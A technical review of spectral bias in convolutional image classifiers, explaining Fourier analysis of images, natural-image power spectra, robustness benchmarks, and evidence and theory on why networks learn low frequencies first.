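# Spectral bias of convolutional networks: why low frequencies are learned first and what that costs under distribution shift

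## Spatial frequency, image statistics and distribution shift

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. In a photograph, the slow patterns are broad shading, large patches of colour and the general layout, while the fast ones are edges, fine texture and noise. Image frequency, or spatial frequency, measures how rapidly a pattern varies by the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Theorists also use the term function frequency for a different quantity, how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. The bias matters in practice because the patterns a network learns first may change with the weather or the camera.

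In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on subjects where texture matters more than outline, including fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue under a microscope. The classifiers based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers associate with background features "such as shading or camera effects". When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images at the mildest of five settings, accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Fog changes an image smoothly, so it alters the broad shading the classifiers relied on.

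### How a network learns from images

The main classifier in those tests was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN) with about 25.6 million adjustable weights. A CNN takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each possible class. Most of its layers perform convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products, so the output is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without these functions, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

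Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, write the usual form as an average over $N$ training images,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x^n), y^n\big),$$

where $x^n$ is an image, $y^n$ its correct label, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer on that one image. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to frequency. If low frequencies come first, the order has to arise from the structure of the network, from the images, from the labels, or from some combination of them.

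### The Fourier transform of a small image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Take a grey image of 32×32 pixels, the size of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It consists of 1,024 brightness values $x(m,n)$, one for each row $m$ and column $n$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform replaces them with 1,024 coefficients:

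$$X(u,v) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{m=0}^{31}\sum_{n=0}^{31} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/32}.$$

The integers $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles down and across the image, each ranging from −16 to 15. Their combined frequency is $f=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ cycles per image. The coefficient at $u=v=0$ gives the average brightness, and the one at $u=0$, $v=1$ measures a wave that goes from light to dark and back once between the left and right edges. At most 16 cycles fit along a side, because a cycle needs at least two pixels, and at that frequency the brightness flips from each pixel to the next. For a colour image, the same calculation runs separately on the red, green and blue channels.

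Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, which gives the strength of the wave, and its angle is the phase, which gives the position of the crests. Since pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ have the same amplitude and opposite phases. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) uses this symmetry to show that half of the coefficients are redundant. The 1,024 complex coefficients therefore contain 1,024 independent real numbers, as many as there are pixels. Adding the waves back together returns the original image exactly.

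Frequencies are also useful for studying CNNs because convolution acts on each frequency separately. Sliding a filter over an image multiplies each of the image's Fourier coefficients by the filter's coefficient at the same frequency (exactly, if the filter wraps around at the edges). Each convolution can therefore strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

Most of what a viewer recognises in an image depends on the phases of its spatial frequencies, which line the waves up into edges and objects. The amplitudes measure how much of each frequency the image contains. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, exchanged the amplitudes of a bird photograph and a snake photograph. The image with the bird's phases and the snake's amplitudes looks like a noisy bird. In images whose statistics are the same at every position, amplitudes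 determine how strongly the brightness of one pixel correlates with that of another. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, show a noise image with the amplitudes of a natural scene. Its pairwise correlations match those of the scene, but it contains nothing recognisable.

### Filtering

Experimenters filter images to find out which frequency band a classifier needs. They transform an image to the frequency domain, set some coefficients to zero and transform it back. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which leaves blurred patches of colour, while a high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, which leaves faint outlines and grain.

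Studies define the filter cut-off differently, so what counts as "low" in one can easily be "middle" in another, and accuracy after filtering means little without the cut-off beside it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) keeps a square block of coefficients whose width is called the bandwidth. Its low-pass filter centres the square on frequency zero, so on a 32×32 image a bandwidth of 15 keeps 225 of the 1,024 coefficients. Its high-pass filter centres the square on the highest frequency, so a bandwidth of 31 keeps 961 coefficients and removes only the 63 with $u=0$ or $v=0$. Şirin and colleagues use a close relative of the Fourier transform, built from cosines alone, and delete coefficients one diagonal at a time, starting from either the low-frequency or the high-frequency corner.

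### The power law of natural images

In photographs of the everyday world, amplitude falls fairly steadily as spatial frequency rises. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured this in six scenes from England and Greece with no buildings or roads. Averaged over all orientations, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so power, the square of amplitude, fell roughly as 1/f². Over a set of images, the power spectrum is the variance at each frequency. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also reported a power slope close to −2, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies.

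Field's explanation is that natural scenes look statistically alike at any viewing distance. Stepping back from a scene shrinks everything in the picture and moves its content to proportionally higher frequencies. If the statistics are to stay the same, the band from $f$ to $2f$ must hold the same total power wherever $f$ lies. The number of coefficients at frequency $f$ grows with the circumference of a circle, $2\pi f$. If each has power $k/f^2$, the total in the band is

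$$\int_{f}^{2f} \frac{k}{s^2}\, 2\pi s\, ds = 2\pi k \ln 2,$$

in which $f$ no longer appears. Every doubling of frequency carries the same power. Field also plotted the energy in each doubling for the six scenes and found it roughly level, though with a good deal of variation between images.

On a 32×32 image, the coefficients can be counted directly. The figures below use a power of exactly 1/f² for each coefficient and exclude the average brightness and the 231 coefficients at 16 cycles or more, nearly all of which are in the corners of the grid.

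| Cycles per image | Coefficients | Share of total power | Average power per coefficient (power at f = 1 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 2 to 4 | 36 | 25% | 0.14 |
| 4 to 8 | 148 | 23% | 0.031 |
| 8 to 16 | 600 | 22% | 0.0074 |

The shares are not quite equal because the coarse grid has few points near its centre. Even so, the last column falls a hundredfold, while the share of power barely changes after the first row. Frequencies below 8, the lower half of the range, hold 78% of the power in 24% of the coefficients, compared with three quarters and one quarter in the smooth idealisation. Low frequencies therefore dominate natural images overwhelmingly when power is compared per coefficient, but hardly at all when it is compared per doubling of frequency.

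The exponent matters just as much, but papers report it inconsistently. Field's 1/f refers to amplitude. *NFIG* (2025), a work on image generation, gives an exponent of about 2 for power, which agrees with Field. Graham and Field give an exponent of about 1.2 for "spatial frequency spectra", which fits the earlier measurements if it refers to amplitude. But Godfrey and colleagues give an exponent of about 1 for power, and *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes an "approximate 1/f power spectrum". If power fell as 1/f, each doubling of frequency would contain twice the power of the one before, and the frequencies from 1 to 8 would hold a little under half of the total up to 16. These two sources most likely give the exponent for amplitude and label it power.

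Real image collections also differ in how power falls with frequency. Randono analysed STL-10, a set of varied photographs, in grey at 96×96 pixels. Apart from strong horizontal and vertical components, power fell roughly as 1/f³. Each doubling of frequency then carries half the power of the one before, so frequencies from 1 to 8 hold about 93% of the total up to 16. Field suggested that scenes such as a field of grass or the night sky might break his rule, and a close-up of grass is fairly similar to the ground-surface photographs in the fog experiment.

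### Distribution shift and how researchers test it

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the images a network is trained on and those it is later used on. Accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training set is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on images that differ from it is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not, so a dog photographed in fog is still labelled a dog. In concept shift, the labelling rule changes, as when a circle belongs to class A in training and class B in testing. No classifier could be expected to predict a concept shift. The common robustness tests concentrate on covariate shift and fall into a few families.

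Synthetic corruptions are the easiest to control. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection widely used to train image classifiers. They applied 15 corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five levels of severity each, producing 75 altered versions of each photograph. An algorithm generates the fog, which differs from image to image. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noise corruptions include a little compression damage. For each corruption, they added up a classifier's errors over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are harder than others. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent benchmark for the small CIFAR-10 images.

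Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean original from each corrupted image in CIFAR-10-C and took the Fourier transform of the difference. The differences caused by fog and contrast changes are mostly at low frequencies. Random pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but they still class it as a high-frequency corruption because natural images have so little power at high frequencies that even modest noise is large by comparison.

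New backgrounds are closer to what a deployed system encounters. NICO++ contains about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories, found by searching for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and each checked by two annotators. All categories share ten contexts, including water and grass, and each category has ten more of its own. Researchers can train on some contexts and test on others, as Şirin and colleagues did by training on four backgrounds and testing on a fifth.

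Other test sets change the medium of the images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.

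One can subtract the clean original from a fogged photograph in ImageNet-C and measure the spectrum of the difference. Renditions, sketches and images with changed backgrounds have no such original, so one can only compare average spectra, for example that of embroideries with that of photographs. This makes frequency-based explanations of failure much easier to test on ImageNet-C than on the shifts people care about most.

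Researchers study why CNNs learn low image frequencies first and how that order affects performance when the test images change. The order may come from the network and gradient descent, from the steep power spectrum of natural images, or from which frequencies happen to separate the classes. Some researchers attribute failures under distribution shift to the low-frequency features that a network learns early, others attribute them to the high-frequency features that it learns late, and a third group doubts that frequency explains the failures at all.

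## What happens to each frequency band as a CNN trains

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) followed the frequency bands during training in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*. They studied a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 over roughly 200 epochs, or passes through the training images.

### The gradient at each epoch

Lin and colleagues computed how the loss responds to each pixel, as gradient descent does for each weight. For an image $X$, the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial X$ is a grid of the same size as the image, and each entry gives the change in the loss per unit of extra brightness at that pixel. They took the Fourier transform of this grid, $G(u,v)$, and added up its squared size over all directions at each frequency $k$:

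$$S_k = \int_0^{2\pi} \left|G(k\cos\varphi,\; k\sin\varphi)\right|^2 d\varphi .$$

A large $S_k$ means that a slight change to the image at frequency $k$ would alter the loss a lot. Lin and colleagues proved that filtering a single gradient gives the same result as computing a separate gradient for each band, which made it practical to repeat the measurement after every epoch and average it over the test images.

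In the first epochs, $S_k$ peaked in the low bands. The peak moved through the middle bands to the high ones within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose much faster in the first 15 epochs than afterwards. The peak moved the same way with the smaller ResNet-18, and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger animal photographs. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network learns low frequencies first and that these account for much of its accuracy on new images. To look for the cause, they also retrained the network on images with altered frequency content.

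The early low-frequency peak is better evidence than the late high-frequency one, because some of the input gradient's high-frequency power comes from the network's architecture, while the low-frequency peak appears despite it. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, puts a high-frequency checkerboard into the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) showed that convolutions that move two pixels at a time, which ResNets use to shrink their feature maps, do the same.

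Lin and colleagues also measured how well the trained network's features separate classes in each band. They fed it filtered images and recorded the 2,048 values in the last layer before the output. For each value, they drew a smoothed histogram per class and scored the separation between classes as one minus the average overlap of the histograms. Low-pass images scored 0.19 when the filter kept frequencies up to 4 cycles and 0.57 when it kept them up to 16. For high-pass images, the score fell quickly as the cut-off rose, and in the highest band the histograms almost coincided. A simple hand-designed description of edge directions, computed from the same filtered images, still differed noticeably between classes. The highest band therefore contained class information that the trained network mostly discarded. This may be partly because the network was not trained on images with only the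 highest frequencies.

### Networks that output an image

Other evidence for "low frequencies first" comes from CNNs that produce images instead of labels. In 2018, Ulyanov and colleagues introduced the deep image prior. A CNN starts with random weights and receives a fixed grid of random noise, $z$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the output matches a single damaged photograph $x_0$:

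$$\min_\theta \; \lVert f_\theta(z) - x_0 \rVert^2 .$$

The method uses no training set or labels. Given enough steps, the network reproduces $x_0$ exactly, including its noise, but partway through, its output is cleaner than $x_0$.

In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) traced this to frequency. They fitted the same clean picture twice from different starting points and measured the distance between the two outputs at each step. The outputs came together when both showed a blurred version of the picture, drifted apart, and came together again when both had acquired the fine detail. Early stopping thus acts like a low-pass filter, removing pixel noise because most of that noise lies at frequencies the network has not yet fitted.

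Chakrabarty and Maji produced the failure this explanation predicts by adding low-frequency noise to two pictures rich in fine detail. After 20 steps the network had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted everything, without ever outputting the clean picture.

Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, measured the order in which frequency bands are learned. At each training step, they divided the output's Fourier amplitudes by the target's and averaged the ratio within each of five bands, so 1 means a perfect match. The low bands approached 1 quickly and the high bands lagged. Image quality was best when the lowest band matched almost perfectly and the highest was still well short of 1, and it declined as the high bands caught up. *Deep Spectral Prior* (2025) replaces the pixel-by-pixel loss with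 one on Fourier amplitudes and offers a proof that this makes early stopping unnecessary.

Convolutional networks do not always learn low frequencies first. Chakrabarty and Maji fitted a one-dimensional signal made of two waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A convolutional network matched the 5-cycle wave after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151, while a network of fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, fitted both at the same rate. When they widened the convolutional network to 1,280 channels per layer, it generally fitted the 50-cycle wave first.

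All of this concerns the frequencies in the network's output. A classifier outputs a handful of class scores, which have no spatial frequency, so the question for classifiers is which frequencies of the input they respond to. Deep Image Prior shows that a CNN trained by gradient descent can produce smooth pictures before detailed ones, but this does not imply that a CNN classifying photographs responds to smooth patterns before detailed ones.

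CNNs that output images also don't all behave alike. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. They proved that in a linear version, a pattern with a tenth of another's variance across the training images takes roughly ten times as long to learn, so the model learns coarse structure long before detail. But when they trained convolutional networks, many patterns emerged at nearly the same time.

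### Which frequencies a trained network uses

A year before Lin and colleagues, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) reported results in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that seem to contradict the low-frequency account. They trained networks on complete images, then removed one ring of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. To avoid choosing "low" and "high" by eye, they gave each ring an equal share of the images' energy, using five rings for small images and ten for larger ones.

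On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of the five rings mattered most, and on photographs of house numbers the second and third did. Lower rings tended to matter more on Restricted ImageNet and a large collection of faces. Abello and colleagues then divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change that the filter had made to the image. On that measure, middle and high frequencies were disproportionately important on all four datasets. This is partly built into the measure, because the mean squared change equals the power removed and high frequencies have little power. On the larger images, the mean squared change shrank much faster from ring to ring than the loss of accuracy did.

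The curves had similar shapes across three families of CNN but varied far more between datasets, so Abello and colleagues suspected that they depended more on the data than on the architecture. They thought "mid-frequency" described the bias better than "high-frequency", and found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cutoff between low and high frequencies. Lin and colleagues tested a single ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images passed through low-pass and high-pass filters at four radii. The network scores 95.4% on unfiltered images, and guessing would score 10%.

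| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Coefficients at or below it, of 1,024 | Accuracy on the low part alone | Accuracy on the high part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 15.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 197 | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 441 | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 795 | 90.7% | 11.4% |

For the same network, the high frequencies look indispensable and the low ones nearly useless when the cut is at 4 cycles, but the opposite appears true when it is at 12. Both cuts are reasonable halfway points. If power falls as 1/f², half the power in a 32×32 image lies below about 4 cycles, so the lower cut splits the spectrum roughly in half by energy. The higher cut splits it roughly in half by radius, since the midpoint between the centre of the frequency grid and its corner is about 11 cycles.

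The four rows can be explained if most of what the network needs lies between 4 and 12 cycles. Every filter that spares this band leaves accuracy above 80%, while a cut at 8 cycles splits the band, and accuracy is 41% or less whichever side is kept. This broadly agrees with what Abello and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their rings are something of a compromise between the two ways of cutting, because they defined a coefficient's energy as its magnitude instead of the usual squared magnitude. If amplitude falls as 1/f, rings of equal total magnitude are about equally wide.

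In 2026, Şirin and colleagues repeated the test with much narrower frequency bands, removing one diagonal of their cosine transform at a time. On CIFAR-10, the 22 lowest diagonals contributed about equally to a ResNet-50's accuracy. Each step adds half a cycle, so these diagonals reach about 11 cycles along each side of the image. Şirin and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between earlier CIFAR-10 studies, including that of Abello and colleagues, to the studies' use of broad bands that differed from one study to another.

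The same architecture gave a very different profile on their photographs of ground surfaces, where the lowest diagonal alone accounted for 28% of accuracy, and for 47% after they shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels across. That diagonal holds one number per colour channel, the average brightness. Abello and colleagues left it out of their rings because removing it distorts the image so badly.

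### Learned first, used most, most sensitive

Discussions of frequency bias often merge three separate claims:

- A network **learns a band first** if its accuracy rests on that band early in training.
- A finished network **uses a band most** if removing the band from the test images costs it the most accuracy.
- A finished network is **most sensitive** to a band if a small change there alters its output the most.

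Even a very simple classifier can use two frequencies equally but be more sensitive to one of them. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the image's Fourier coefficients, with weight $w_f$ at frequency $f$. The sensitivity at $f$ is $|w_f|$, but the typical contribution to the score is $|w_f|\,a_f$, where $a_f$ is the typical amplitude of that frequency in the images. If amplitude falls as 1/f and the waves with 1 and 16 cycles contribute equally, the weight at 16 cycles must be 16 times as large, so the classifier is 16 times as sensitive to the finer wave. In a squared measure such as $S_k$, the difference for each coefficient is 256-fold.

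Lin and colleagues call their gradient spectrum "learning priority", but it measures the network's sensitivity at each epoch. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) defines a model's Fourier sensitivity by the same calculation, and proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the input's Fourier coefficients. A network can react strongly to a band without relying on it, so the 180 epochs with a high-frequency peak are compatible with a finished network that gets almost no class information from the highest band. Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat maps, which record the errors caused by adding one wave at a time to the test images, also measure sensitivity.

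Recent measurements of sensitivity are mixed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, after fine-tuning on a classification task. They blended one image into another from a different class within a single frequency band, leaving the other bands unchanged. They defined sensitivity as the total movement of the class score during the blend, divided by the distance between the two images in that band. Their low band covered the bottom 25% of the frequency range and their high band the top 20%.

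The ResNet-50 version was more sensitive to the low band (3.28) than to the high band (2.06). The ResNet-101 version, which uses a deeper network of the same family, was more sensitive to the high band (7.45) than to the low band (4.24). Two closely related CNNs can therefore differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to after training.

*EfficientTrain++* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) filtered ImageNet images to test directly whether low frequencies are learned first. The model was DeiT-Small, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When it was trained on low-pass images, its accuracy at first rose almost exactly as it did on complete images. The two accuracy curves separated only midway through training, and later still when the filter kept more frequencies. When the model was trained on complete images, low-pass filtering the test images did not lower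 its accuracy early in training. A training schedule based on these results, which starts with low frequencies and mild image distortions, shortened the training of several architectures, including the CNNs ResNet and ConvNeXt, without loss of accuracy.

*Hypernym Bias* (2025), however, found that a ResNet-50 did not depend more on low frequencies early in training than late. The study tested whether early learning of low frequencies explains why classifiers learn broad categories, such as animals, before narrow ones, such as terriers. It measured the network's accuracy on blurred ImageNet test images relative to its accuracy on sharp ones, at epochs 10 and 195. The result held for both broad and narrow categories, and also for a transformer, ViT-B/16, at epochs 5 and 140.

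Timing may explain part of the conflict. The shift that Lin and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 lasted 20 epochs, or a million images. Ten epochs of ImageNet are nearly 13 million images. If the low-frequency phase lasts for a similar number of images on ImageNet, a test at epoch 10 comes far too late to catch it. Timing does not explain the conflicting results for the two transformers, since DeiT-Small's low-frequency phase lasted much longer than five epochs. The filters also differed. Wang and colleagues used a sharp cutoff at a fixed radius, whereas a Gaussian blur also weakens the middle frequencies, which matter most to a fully trained CIFAR-10 network.

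## The view that the network and gradient descent cause the bias

Lin and colleagues observed that low frequencies dominate the first epochs on CIFAR-10. One explanation is that a neural network trained by gradient descent learns smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, whatever the data. The evidence for this is strong, but nearly all of it concerns function frequency, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. Whether this tendency explains why a CNN learns coarse image patterns before fine ones depends on how function frequency relates to image frequency.

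### Sine waves and straight segments

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to take a single number between 0 and 1 and output the sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that range. The network had six layers of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Its output matched the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the 50-cycle wave had ten times the amplitude of the 5-cycle wave. The 50-cycle wave then contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error, so a procedure that reduced the largest error first would have fitted that wave first.

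A ReLU network with one input can only produce straight segments that meet at kinks, and this limits its high frequencies. Suppose the slope changes by $s_j$ at a kink at position $z_j$. The second derivative of the output $f$ is then zero along every segment and has a spike of size $s_j$ at each kink. Differentiating twice multiplies the Fourier transform by $-k^2$, where $k$ is the function frequency, so (leaving aside the ends of the interval)

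$$-k^2 \hat f(k) = \sum_j s_j\, e^{-ikz_j}, \qquad |\hat f(k)| \le \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j |s_j| .$$

The amplitude at frequency $k$ cannot exceed the total bending divided by $k^2$. A wave with 50 cycles bends a hundred times as much as a wave of the same height with 5 cycles.

For a network with $d$ inputs, Rahaman and colleagues proved that the amplitude at frequency $k$ falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction. It can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$, but only in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between linear regions. The number of linear regions and the steepest slope together limit the overall size of the amplitude. The steepest slope depends on the size of the weights, which gradient descent increases only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies late. In the sine-wave experiment, the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. When Rahaman and colleagues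 randomly perturbed all the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies deteriorated much more than the low ones, which suggests that high frequencies depend on finely tuned combinations of weights.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, reported the same order, including in real image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, too many for a direct Fourier transform, so they blurred the labels instead. For each training image, they averaged the labels of all the images, giving more weight to those with more similar pixel values. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the labels and the remainder as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs in the same way. In a small CNN and in VGG16, a much larger one, the low-frequency part of the output approached that of the labels much faster than the high-frequency part did.

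A proof for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, tanh, shows that the lower of two frequencies almost always produces the larger gradient when the weights are small. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to general deep networks and links the effect to the smoothness of the network.

Other iterative methods do not share this order, which strengthens the case that the network is responsible. Xu and colleagues solved the same differential equation with a network and with the Jacobi method, which improves a guess step by step. The network removed low-frequency errors first, while the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first.

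### How training time grows with frequency

A more exact theory predicts how long each function frequency takes to learn. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. Because all inputs share the same weights, a gradient step that corrects the output for input $x$ also shifts the output for input $x'$. The shift is proportional to

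$$K(x,x') = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta},\, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The kernel is large when both outputs respond to the same weights in the same way, as they usually do for similar inputs. A smooth pattern of errors therefore disappears quickly, because neighbouring inputs have errors of the same sign and correcting one helps to correct the rest. When the errors alternate in sign from one input to the next, the corrections largely cancel.

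In a very wide network, the weights barely move during training, and the kernel stays almost constant. The errors on the training set then separate into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, give the equation for the size $\hat e_i$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$\frac{d\hat e_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i \hat e_i, \qquad \hat e_i(t) = \hat e_i(0)\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

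Patterns with large eigenvalues vanish early in training, and those with small eigenvalues linger.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The error patterns are then sine waves, and the eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles is about $1/(\pi^2 k^2)$. With a step size $\eta$, the number of steps needed to shrink the error to a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value is

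$$t_k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\lambda_k} \approx \frac{\pi^2 k^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta},$$

so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as many steps. When they trained real networks, the exponent came out at 1.94 for the two-layer network, 1.94 for a deeper one and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network. For inputs on a sphere, training time grew roughly as $k^3$, and their calculations suggested that the exponent keeps rising roughly in step with the number of input dimensions.

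That rule describes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are nothing like that. If it held for them, doubling the function frequency would double training time once for each input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so almost no useful image classifier could be trained. Rahaman and colleagues found that high function frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a contorted low-dimensional surface within the larger space. Basri and colleagues left open how far results for nearly constant weights apply to large practical systems. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, limits the kernel explanation to some architectures and certain situations.

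### Design choices that strengthen or weaken the bias

If the network and its training procedure cause the bias, changing either should change it even when the data stay the same. In an extreme case, Basri and colleagues found that a two-layer network without a constant offset in each unit could not learn a wave with three cycles around the circle, although it could learn one with four.

The strength of the bias also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, explain that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as a power of frequency for ReLU, but exponentially for smooth functions such as tanh. The bias towards low function frequencies is therefore stronger with tanh. When they used small networks to reconstruct very smooth functions from theoretical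 physics, ReLU gave rougher and less accurate results than the smooth activations. Width has a more limited effect. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) reports that widening a network shifts the eigenvalues but leaves their rate of decay unchanged, whereas encoding the inputs as waves of several frequencies can flatten the decay.

Jiang and colleagues replaced ordinary gradient descent with preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix that compensates for directions in which the loss changes slowly. In the Gauss-Newton version, every error pattern shrinks at the same rate, apart from those with eigenvalues below a numerical cut-off. In the Levenberg-Marquardt version, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks at the rate $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a damping constant. If two patterns have eigenvalues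 of 100 and 1, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the first 100 times as fast as the second. With Levenberg-Marquardt and $\mu=1$, the ratio is only about two.

When a small network was trained with Gauss-Newton to fit a sum of sine waves, its errors at the ten lowest frequencies fell at nearly the same rate, as the theory predicts. This advantage disappeared once the network left the nearly linear regime. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levenberg-Marquardt gave lower final test accuracy than ordinary optimisers, but switching to an ordinary optimiser after 2,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy.

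### A classifier that responds only to a checkerboard

All these results are about function frequency. To see how far they reach into images, take a grey picture of 32×32 pixels and a classifier whose score is the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{m=0}^{31}\sum_{n=0}^{31} (-1)^{m+n}\, x(m,n).$$

The score is positive for one alignment of the squares and negative for the opposite one. It equals the Fourier coefficient at $u=v=-16$, the highest frequency on the grid (about 22.6 cycles per image). Changing the image at any other frequency does not change the score.

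Yet $g$ is a weighted sum of pixels. It changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of images, so only a constant function has a lower function frequency. The average brightness of a picture is also a weighted sum of pixels, and it depends only on image frequency zero. In the theory of Basri and colleagues, $g$ and average brightness both have $k=1$ and the same eigenvalue, so the network learns them equally fast. Conversely, a score that rises and falls many times as average brightness increases has a high function frequency, although it depends only on the lowest image frequency.

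The theorems therefore do not by themselves imply that a CNN learns low image frequencies first. That conclusion needs an extra premise about the images, because Xu and colleagues defined their principle for what they call response frequency and explicitly set image frequency aside. If power falls as 1/f², for instance, the checkerboard coefficient has 1/512 of the power of a wave with one cycle. The checkerboard score then hardly varies from one photograph to the next, which could make the network learn that pattern much more slowly. In that case the photographs would determine which patterns the network learns first, even if gradient descent makes their statistics matter.

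### Function frequency in trained image classifiers

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses two methods to measure the frequency of the functions that modern classifiers learn. The first extends an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, who added a wave to the labels of MNIST digits and found that networks fitted slow waves before fast ones. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues moved part of each CIFAR-10 label from the correct class to the others, by an amount that varied as a sine wave with the overall magnitude of the image. They then checked how readily networks reproduced the wave on new images. Networks fitted the slowest waves almost immediately and did not learn the fastest within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given wave more readily.

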